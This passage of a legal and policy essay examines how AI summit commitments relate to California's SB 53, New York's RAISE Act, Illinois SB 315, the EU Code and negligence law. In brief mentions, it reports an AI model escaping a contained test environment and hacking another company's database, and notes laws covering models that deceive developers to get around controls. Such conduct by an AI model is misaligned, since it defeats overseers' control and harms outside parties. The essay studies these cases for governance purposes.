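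Wildeford also has doubts about this route from voluntary commitments to legislation. Companies can drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and withdrew that promise in 2025. Aviation had decades to move from custom to regulation, and legislators may not have that long with AI.

### How to tell whether a summit caused a law

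Matching text is the most direct evidence that a summit commitment influenced a law. If a statute repeats an unusual phrase or an odd combination of duties from a summit document, its drafters probably used that document, but both texts may be based on an older source.

A summit cannot be the source of a bill that predates it. Timing cannot prove that a summit influenced a later bill, though, because almost everything in AI policy in 2024 and 2025 came after at least one summit.

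Drafters sometimes say in committee papers, speeches and interviews where they got their ideas. These statements are valuable but not neutral, because a sponsor facing heavy lobbying gains a lot by saying that a bill only requires companies to do what they have already promised.

The hardest part of judging whether the summit led to legislation is working out what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this, but it helps to look at what companies and legislators had already begun before the summit, and at places that took part and passed no law.

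### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described its terms in September 2025, shortly before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year.

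Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

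The company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law on 19 December 2025 (Office of State Senator Andrew Gounardes, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). The legislature had passed a tougher version in June, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*). Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, negotiators removed the whistleblower protections and compulsory outside audits, and adopted California's size threshold (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). The signed act sets a maximum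 fine of $1 million for a first violation and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It also creates a state office that will receive the companies' reports and can write further transparency rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law has much the same structure but stricter checks on compliance. From 2028, large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

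The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. These duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the EU's AI Office can extend them to smaller models. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to meet the duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The European Commission can fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

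| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm it is mainly about | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same scale | Same scale | Much wider: also a single death, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
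| Outside evaluation | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Yearly audit from 2028 | Required, with exceptions |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Voluntary; the Act's duties began in August 2025 |

None of this money goes to victims. SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, a statement from the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener. California's Attorney General seeks the penalties. IAPP reports that the New York legislature did not intend to create a private right of action, meaning a right for individuals to sue under the act, but left other laws unchanged. The EU's AI Act contains no right to compensation. A breach might still help a claimant in an ordinary negligence case.

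### Seoul and Sacramento side by side

The Seoul commitments and SB 53 are similar enough to compare clause by clause. The left column follows AGORA's copy of the commitments, and the right column follows the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | Publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" | "Write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework |
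| Thresholds | Set levels of severe risk that would be intolerable without mitigation | Describe the thresholds for spotting capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
| Changes of approach | Announce them publicly, with reasons | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Outsiders | Explain how, "if at all", they take part | Describe the use of third parties, and report their involvement for each new model |
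| Model weights | Robust security for unreleased weights | Describe the security for unreleased weights |
| Inside the company | Assign roles and resources, and review them | Describe the governance practices that put the framework into effect |
| A model that is too dangerous | Do not develop or deploy it | Review the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy it |

Six of the seven rows match closely in substance, including details such as unreleased weights and reasons for changes. From the text alone, one would guess that SB 53 was based on the Seoul commitments or that both drew on a common source.

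The two differ in the last row because California did not copy the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company must comply with its own framework, so such a promise becomes enforceable if the framework includes it. If the framework leaves it out, no other clause in the law requires the company to hold back the model.

### What sponsors and committees said

Lawmakers mostly trace SB 53 to California. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named three inspirations, which were Wiener's earlier bill SB 1047, the EU AI Act, and the report of a working group that Newsom had convened. It did not mention Seoul. Wiener gave the committee a similar history in a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, starting with SB 1047 and moving on to the governor's veto and then the working group.

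Wiener's press office said that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments to test their models and establish safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". This description fits the commitments made at the Seoul summit well, but the office did not name the summit, and all four companies had also made promises to the White House in 2023.

The timing further weakens the case for Seoul, because California's legislators were already considering similar requirements before the summit. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before Seoul. The bill called for developers to have safety protocols, risk assessments and safeguards. It also would have required the ability to shut a model down, which went beyond what Seoul asked for.

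One product of the summits did reach California's legislators, the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley had commissioned. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) opened its analysis of SB 53 with a passage from the report. According to the passage, rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. A law that mainly makes companies disclose what they know is a natural response to this dilemma, since it produces evidence without prescribing much. The September analysis also took its general classification of AI risks from the report. The summits seem to have contributed more to the scientific case for the bill than to its contents.

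New York's RAISE Act has the clearest link to the Seoul summit. Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the state assembly, told IAPP that it largely sought to replicate the promises companies had made to the Biden administration and at Seoul, such as safety plans and red-teaming. He said the companies' behaviour had not matched those promises, so New York was holding them to "even less than what they promised". TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes him as saying on television that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law".

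Bores had a reason to put it this way, because opponents were calling his bill extreme. *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, his longer argument for the bill, instead compares it to New York's cybersecurity rules of 2017 and 2019, which require firms to run a security programme, document it and report breaches. It says that companies had failed to keep their voluntary commitments. Both accounts may be sincere, since Bores took the duties from a list that companies had accepted at Seoul and the way to enforce them from state cybersecurity law.

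Signing the Seoul commitments did not commit a company to supporting legislation, however. The AI Alliance, an industry association that includes the Seoul signatories IBM and Meta, told New York's legislators that developers could not foresee every harm and that the bill would create busywork without clear standards.

The Seoul commitments' influence on Illinois's SB 315, if any, was probably indirect. SB 315 follows the pattern of the California and New York laws, and CSIS notes that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts. The most distinctive duty in SB 315, the annual audit, cannot have come from the Seoul commitments, which made outside checks optional.

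The EU Code rests on a law that the European Commission proposed in 2021, two years before Bletchley. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed that law more than any summit did, because it prompted European legislators to hurriedly add rules for general-purpose models. The Code was drafted after the Seoul summit and involved some of the same people. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. This overlap makes some exchange of ideas almost certain, but it is little evidence of whether the summits influenced the Code or the reverse.

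### Would the laws have come anyway?

The strongest rival explanation is that the Seoul summit and the California legislature both copied what companies were already doing. Companies started publishing safety policies in September 2023, according to METR, before any summit had taken place. In a letter to the legislature supporting SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed.

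Part of the Seoul text also predates the Seoul summit. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), released that September, companies promise to "develop and deploy advanced AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges". The Seoul version is nearly the same, but refers to "frontier AI models and systems" and "the world's greatest challenges". The borrowing isn't surprising, because the White House had consulted 20 governments, including those of Britain and South Korea, which later hosted the Seoul summit.

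The main numerical threshold in the American laws, 10^26 operations, comes from President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to CSIS. The Seoul commitments give no figure for computing power and instead define frontier AI by what a model can do.

CSIS calls the whole process "coevolution". It argues that between late 2023 and 2025 the same few companies, academics and campaign groups worked on nearly all of these texts at once, sometimes with money from the same donors. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for instance, was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and a co-author of the report that Newsom commissioned. If this is right, the texts are alike because they share contributors and not because one of them led to the others.

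Coevolution explains the shared content better than it explains why some bills passed and others failed. The summits' influence is more plausible on that second question. CSIS finds that the most burdensome proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law, and the Seoul summit helped make frameworks an industry practice. By Wildeford's count, Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published their first frameworks around the deadline at the Paris summit. By the time SB 53 and the RAISE Act went through their legislatures later in 2025, every leading American developer had produced, in some form, the document the bills' sponsors were asking for.

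The New York sponsors made a similar argument about Europe that August. The Office of State Senator Andrew Gounardes' *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025) pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had just signed the EU Code. The sponsors said that nobody could now claim such safeguards were impossible to follow. Voluntary signatures take away that objection to a bill even when its text comes from elsewhere.

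California would probably have passed a law very like SB 53 without the Seoul summit, given SB 1047, the working group and the policies companies already had. It is less certain that New York would have passed its law, because the sponsor cited Seoul, though he also cited the White House promises. The EU would have had binding duties in any case. Seoul probably increased the number of companies with frameworks, which made it politically easier to require one.

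### What the law adds to the promise

A penalty of $1 million is small for these companies. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for a watchdog group in 2026, put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of nearly $20 billion a year, or $1 million about every 26 minutes. The maximum European penalty for a company with that revenue would be $600 million.

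Amendments in the legislature weakened SB 53 considerably. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential. Business groups still objected that the fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes.

Without audits, SB 53 offers no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law does protect certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the disclosure rules. It also prohibits materially false statements about how a company follows its framework,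 unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

Turning a voluntary commitment into law can also change the commitment. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher found the new document much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the voluntary policy's core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

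SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own rules but sets few minimum rules, so the easiest way to comply is to promise less. A company that wrote an ambitious framework for the Seoul summit risked its reputation. Filing the same framework in California adds a legal risk that a rival with a vague framework avoids.

Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the lack of prescription may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define good standards. Anthropic told the legislature that, without a law, competition would give developers growing reasons to cut back on safety and disclosure. Even a low legal minimum requires companies to publish something.

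While disclosure duties were becoming law, legislators were dropping liability from their bills. SB 1047 would have made large developers liable for catastrophic harm from their models, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the working group he then convened barely discussed legal liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills after the veto generally moved towards transparency and away from liability. The summits did not cause this shift, but the Seoul commitments fitted it because they gave legislators a ready list of duties that do not require developers to compensate anyone for harm.

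### The British bill

The United Kingdom hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the Seoul summit, so its Parliament should have been among the first to pass a statute if summit commitments readily became law.

In September 2024 the UK government was drafting an AI bill. The press reported that the bill would make AI companies' existing voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length public body. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), which the Tony Blair Institute wrote with people from industry, universities and civil society, approved of the general aim and called the Seoul commitments a good starting point for binding rules.

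But the institute advised ministers not to copy the commitments into an act of parliament. It argued that some would not translate easily into legal duties and that companies had signed several overlapping sets. It also thought thresholds and testing methods were changing too quickly to fix in primary legislation, so it wanted parliament to set principles and leave technical details to expert bodies. These points are reasonable, but they also show how much work is needed to turn voluntary commitments into law that courts can apply.

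A year later, the commitments still had only political force in Britain. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* reports that dozens of UK lawmakers publicly accused Google in 2025 of violating its AI safety commitments. Had the promised act been in force, they could have asked a regulator to investigate. The 2024 plan appears to have stalled. Of the nine leading sets of frontier AI rules and proposals that CSIS compared in mid-2026, six were American state bills and none was British.

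The British case is strong evidence that summits do not produce laws by themselves. The government had diplomatic prestige, a technical institute and the companies' signatures, but it did not pass a law. California did, with a determined senator whose bill predated the Seoul summit, a governor who had promised to return to the subject, and many of the companies within its borders.

### Federal pre-emption

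A US federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. A single act of Congress could therefore undo most of the US legislation that codifies the voluntary commitments, and members have tried several times to pass one.

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz pushed for a federal budget bill to include a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. The attempt failed narrowly, according to the Center for AI Safety, and he soon revived the idea. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funds for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do it. Its recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks, Gallagher notes. If Congress had accepted them as written,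 publishing a framework would have become voluntary again in California and New York.

The next political change also came from outside the summits. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and restricted its release. The White House briefly considered requiring developers to submit their most capable models for review before release. In June it settled for a voluntary arrangement, CSIS reports.

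In the same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, with federal rules for frontier developers and a broad pre-emption clause. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the clause could override the frontier laws of all three states. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its sweeping pre-emption meant it would do more harm than good overall.

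Pre-emption need not erase what the states have codified, since the draft's definitions resemble theirs and are in places broader. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a critical safety incident under the draft would not require actual harm, and a catastrophe would not have to arise from a single incident. But the draft left out incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which California's law covers. That law, SB 53, itself allows a limited federal takeover, since the state can accept compliance with a federal law that is at least as strict.

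On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the frontier part of the draft as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). It would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

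As of early December 2026, neither Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act nor Senator Adam Schiff's newer, stricter MONITOR Act is law. Both bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and both would let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The less prescriptive FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Neither bill would override stronger state laws, nor would the SAFE AI Act, a third proposal that is still a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

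Schiff's published reasons have little to do with the summits. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) cited Congress's failure to regulate social media, developers losing control of AI agents, and warnings from the industry itself. Yet his licensing system would put into law a version of the Seoul promise that California left out. It would bar companies from releasing models that are too dangerous, and the government rather than the company would decide which models those are.

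Trahan and Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills, because bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The new Congress could also return to broad pre-emption. Until Congress passes a law, the duty in the United States to publish and follow a safety framework depends on state legislatures and on the courts where the federal task force may challenge their laws.

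## How a commitment can raise the standard of care in negligence

Penalties under the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois go to the state, and many other places have no such law. Someone injured by an AI model can still sue for negligence, because negligence law covers almost any activity that puts others at risk and needs no new statute. It is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today, according to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). A summit text cannot give anyone a legal claim, but a lawyer can present it to a judge or jury as evidence.

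### What the claimant has to prove

The parts of a negligence claim are duty, breach, causation and damage (Choi, 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). The claimant has to show that each is more likely than not.

Duty means that the defendant owed care to people like the claimant. American courts now define this very broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants seldom contest it when someone has suffered physical harm. If a court doubted it, the claimant could argue that the company took on a duty by promising to protect the public. Such arguments can fail. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes a 2017 ruling in litigation over Syngenta's corn, in which a federal court in Kansas refused to derive a duty from an alleged undertaking to follow an industry policy, although the claimants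 in that case had lost only money.

Breach means that the defendant took less than reasonable care. Summit texts are most useful for establishing breach, because there is no established standard of reasonable care for frontier models, and a public commitment by sixteen companies is at least a starting point.

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness, and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable for the defendant to be liable. A promise to run tests does not prove that the tests would have prevented the harm. The International AI Safety Report may be more useful than any promise for showing that the harm was foreseeable.

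Damage normally means injury to a person or to property, and American courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone. Because negligence requires damage, a company could break every promise it made in Seoul and owe nothing in negligence if no harm followed.

### Custom, company policy and statute

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held tugboat owners negligent for not equipping their tugs with working radio receivers. Without them, the crews missed the forecasts of a storm and lost their cargo. Only some tugs carried receivers at the time, so the owners could say that they had done no worse than much of the trade. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to prudence, but that some precautions are so important that even "their universal disregard" does not excuse omitting them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues,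 2025) explains the result as a comparison between the cost of a receiver and the value of the cargo lost without one.

Both sides can therefore use industry custom as evidence, though it does not settle the case. A claimant can cite the practices of careful rivals to show that a precaution was available and affordable, while a defendant can cite the rest of the industry to show that its own conduct was normal.

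A commitment becomes evidence of custom only once companies carry it out. METR counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks by December 2025, so a frontier developer without one now looks unusual. Showing that companies customarily hold back dangerous models would be much harder, because outsiders seldom learn why a release was late. Hurwitz and Lu add that custom deserves weight because it reflects what an industry has learned over time, and the AI industry has had little time to learn.

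A company's own rules can also count against it. If the battery manufacturer's manual requires a test of every batch and the staff skipped one, the neighbour's lawyer will use the manual as evidence. Judges usually allow this but do not treat an internal rule as the legal standard. This is sensible, because otherwise a firm that aimed higher than the law requires would face more liability than a rival that wrote nothing down. Hurwitz and Lu report that in Saunders v. Consumers Energy, a 2022 maritime case, a federal court in Michigan treated the company's internal standards as relevant but not decisive. An AI company's safety framework is also an internal rule, but the company has published it, and a company that signed in Seoul has promised to act on it. Judges may find that harder to dismiss as a private aspiration.

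Breach of a safety statute is stronger evidence of carelessness. Many American courts treat it as proof, under a doctrine called negligence per se, if the legislature wrote the statute to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm they suffered. New York's highest court applied the doctrine in 1920 to a traveller who drove without the lights the law required after dark. Six years later the court refused to apply it to a man who had injured a patient while practising medicine without a licence, because the missing licence did not show that the treatment was careless.

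Summit promises don't get this treatment because no legislature enacted them. State laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks might get it, but courts often give less weight to flexible duties and to duties that individuals cannot enforce. A company that filed an incident report late would also be in much the same position as the unlicensed doctor, unless the delay itself caused harm.

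Hurwitz and Lu surveyed 107 American cases that discuss industry standards. They found that compliance almost never settled a case for the defendant, and that non-compliance was rarely enough for the claimant without other evidence. This general finding fits the older doctrine well, but the sample is not comprehensive. Hurwitz and Lu also drafted the survey with ChatGPT before revising it, so anyone relying on a particular case should check it.

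### England and other common-law countries

Courts in England, Canada and Australia also ask whether the defendant took reasonable care, but they handle some evidence differently. English judges decide almost every negligence claim without a jury, so they have less reason to worry that an official-looking commitment will mislead jurors who have never seen one.

English law has no doctrine of negligence per se. Judges ask whether Parliament meant a statute to let injured people sue, and if it did not, a breach does not by itself give them a claim. The Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1983 that breaking a statute is only evidence of negligence. A claimant who can rely on a statute may therefore do better in New York than in London or Toronto. The difference matters little to a claimant who has only a voluntary commitment to rely on.

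English courts judge professionals by the Bolam test, from a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would have approved of what they did, even if other doctors disagree. A judge can still reject an opinion that makes no logical sense. The test still applies when clinicians use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). American courts similarly defer to the customs of doctors and lawyers.

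The effect of summit commitments depends heavily on whether judges would treat AI engineers as professionals. If they did, a developer could defend itself by showing that a respectable group of its peers also skipped a test, and The T.J. Hooper would be of little help to the claimant. Choi thinks this standard arguably fits AI better because practices are changing so quickly. Obviously unacceptable conduct would still count as negligent, and experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court.

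The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs with support from the Ministry of Justice, issued a legal statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the taskforce regards negligence as the main route to liability where the parties have no contract, and sees no conceptual reason why it should not apply to AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* adds that the taskforce expects judges to adapt existing doctrines gradually and by analogy. The statement is guidance that does not bind courts, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out. Under this approach, an English judge could weigh a summit commitment along with the other circumstances, without any special rule.

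### How much force scholars give voluntary promises

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) made a modest version of the argument three days after leaders met in Seoul in May 2024. On its account, developers already owe a general duty of care, and American courts treat a failure to follow safety standards, customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Better industry standards would therefore give juries a benchmark for judging a developer's conduct, even if no legislature changed liability law.

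They see some advantages in this over relying on a regulator alone. A court can judge an accident on its facts, whereas a regulator has to keep its rules up to date with the technology. Lobbyists would have to influence many judges in many states instead of one agency. Meeting the regulator's minimum is normally not a complete defence, so a developer has a reason to do more.

They would still choose regulation if they could have only one of the two. Lawsuits can take years, and most viable claims settle before a judge can set a precedent. Liability also deters only companies that recognise their own risks, and the developer most eager to release a model may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

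In the 2026 article, Ramakrishnan defends negligence against scholars who would replace it with strict liability or product liability. One reason is that negligence covers models that a developer uses only internally, weights stolen from a badly protected server, and weights that a developer gives away, even if no product is sold. In a negligence case, a court can also consider a model's benefits to the public, whereas strict liability might push developers to withhold useful capabilities.

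Ramakrishnan also wants courts to extend the developer's duty to model behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. Negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a model that defrauds a customer or causes a child severe distress may leave the victim without a claim. When a model has plainly malfunctioned, Ramakrishnan would have courts let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction, without expert evidence of what the developer did wrong.

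Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions. A safety framework listing what a model must never do would then be a convenient record of those intentions, which would give published commitments a larger role than they have in existing doctrine.

Kierans and colleagues go further and argue that voluntary standards already carry legal force in the United States. Their main example is guidance in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, suggests that developers have a plan for halting work on a system that poses unacceptable risk. The companies promised something close to this in Seoul. In the White House commitments of 2023, companies had also named NIST's risk management framework as an example of how they could develop and adopt shared standards. Kierans and colleagues conclude that many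 developers are already breaching a duty of care because they apparently lack such a plan.

That goes too far, because NIST leaves users free to apply its framework to suit their needs. The T.J. Hooper allows a court to demand more than custom, but it does not make a voluntary document the standard of reasonable care. The lack of a plan also causes no injury until a company fails to stop when it should have, and most of the cases in Hurwitz and Lu's survey suggest a weaker role for such standards. But Kierans and colleagues are right that a company that has acknowledged a catastrophic risk and publicly committed to a precaution will struggle to call that precaution unreasonable.

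The American Law Institute is working on the same questions. It is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and American courts often follow its summaries of the common law. Its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* reports that its council approved a project on AI in October 2024. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. Its lead drafters are Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* quotes Geistfeld as explaining that the institute is writing a set of principles because there is not yet enough case law to restate.

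In a May 2026 interview, Geistfeld discussed testing, monitoring and the growing importance of industry best practices, according to Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026). The institute scheduled a discussion of a draft for 26 June. Only members and participants can read the drafts, so the public cannot tell how much weight the drafts give to voluntary commitments. The participants include judges, trial lawyers and people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. If the final text describes outside evaluation as part of reasonable care, American claimants will probably cite it more often than any summit declaration.

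### Foreseeability and the International AI Safety Report

In 1837 an English court decided a case about a haystack that had caught fire and damaged nearby buildings. Neighbours had repeatedly warned its owner, Menlove, that the hay might catch fire, but he believed it would not. The court held him liable because it measured his conduct against what a prudent person would have done, and it did not accept his poor judgement as an excuse.

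The International AI Safety Report could serve as a similar warning to AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that when experts in industry and academia warn of serious misuse, and companies acknowledge the possibility, courts are more likely to treat the misuse as foreseeable. The report gathers such warnings from a large international group of experts, so a defendant would struggle to dismiss them as the opinion of a few alarmists. A claimant could also use the report to show that a warning had been published, without having to prove that every finding was correct.

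Choi notes that a developer can be liable if the general nature of the harm was foreseeable, even if the way it came about was not. Evidence about AI-assisted hacking in general may therefore be enough to establish foreseeability, even if nobody predicted an attack on a particular factory.

However, a document is weaker evidence of what the industry knew before it was published. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Mississippi case in which the court held that an engineering standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. By the same reasoning, the report's second edition, published in February 2026, would be good evidence about a model released in March 2026 but much weaker evidence about one released in autumn 2025. A claimant suing over the earlier model would have to rely on the January 2025 edition or on the studies behind the new one.

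The report makes no policy recommendations, so it is less useful for showing breach. A developer could accept that an attack was foreseeable and still argue that its precautions were reasonable. Some judges may also reject the claim before reaching breach. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability was socially undesirable.

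Companies' own disclosures may make the report less necessary. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model could do so. The article also describes how an OpenAI model recently escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar hypothetical case, in which a model wrote a computer worm during testing and the worm escaped. A developer that has such an accident in future would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

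### An invented example: the skipped evaluation

Suppose a company called Northgate AI is about to release a model. The company and the figures are invented. There is a 1% chance that criminals will use the model to destroy $1 billion of factory machinery. An outside evaluation of the model's hacking abilities would cost $2 million and reduce that chance to 0.5%, because Northgate would fix what the evaluators found. Northgate skips the evaluation to meet its launch date, and the attack happens.

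Fifteen years after The T.J. Hooper, Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Omitting a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the reduction in probability. Northgate's evaluation would have reduced the expected loss by (1% − 0.5%) × $1 billion, or $5 million. Skipping it was careless because it would have cost $2 million. The evaluation would have been worth its price if it cut the chance of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points.

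Jurors seldom do this calculation, but they weigh much the same factors. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) lists these as the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the potential harm and the burden of adequate safeguards. In a real trial nobody would know the probabilities, so Northgate's expert could testify that the evaluation would have cut the risk only from 1% to 0.9%. That would have saved $1 million in expected losses, less than the evaluation's $2 million cost.

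Now suppose that Northgate had made the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework promising an outside evaluation before every major release. It could hardly claim that the evaluation was impractical, or that it had never thought of a danger its own framework describes. The promise also suggests that Northgate's staff thought such evaluations worthwhile before anyone sued. But it does not show how much the evaluation would have reduced the risk, so the experts could still dispute that.

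Most of this evidence comes from the framework, not the Seoul text, which left outside evaluation optional. If the framework hadn't promised outside evaluation, the claimant would have had much less evidence.

The formula would give the same result if Northgate had never signed anything or published a framework, because the cost of the evaluation and the danger of the model do not depend on its commitments. The law holds all developers to the same objective standard, and Choi observes that ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse. The claimant would have to use rivals' conduct to show that such evaluations were available and affordable. Other companies' promises would not bind Northgate, as its lawyers would point out, but the jury could still consider what those companies did.

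| What the parties dispute | Northgate signed and promised an evaluation | Northgate never signed |
|---|---|---|
| Was the attack foreseeable? | Its own framework describes the danger | Public warnings, such as the International AI Safety Report |
| Was an evaluation practical? | It promised one before every major release | Evidence of what rivals do |
| Was it worth the cost? | The promise suggests so, but experts may disagree | Expert evidence |
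| Would it have prevented the attack? | The promise does not help | Expert evidence alone |

The claimant could lose on the last of these points. The evaluation would have prevented about half of such attacks, which is not enough because the claimant has to show that prevention was more likely than not. On these statistics alone, Northgate would win, even though it was careless by the Hand formula and broke a public promise. The claimant would need evidence about the particular attack, for example that the same evaluators had found the same weakness in a rival's model.

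### Objections and replies

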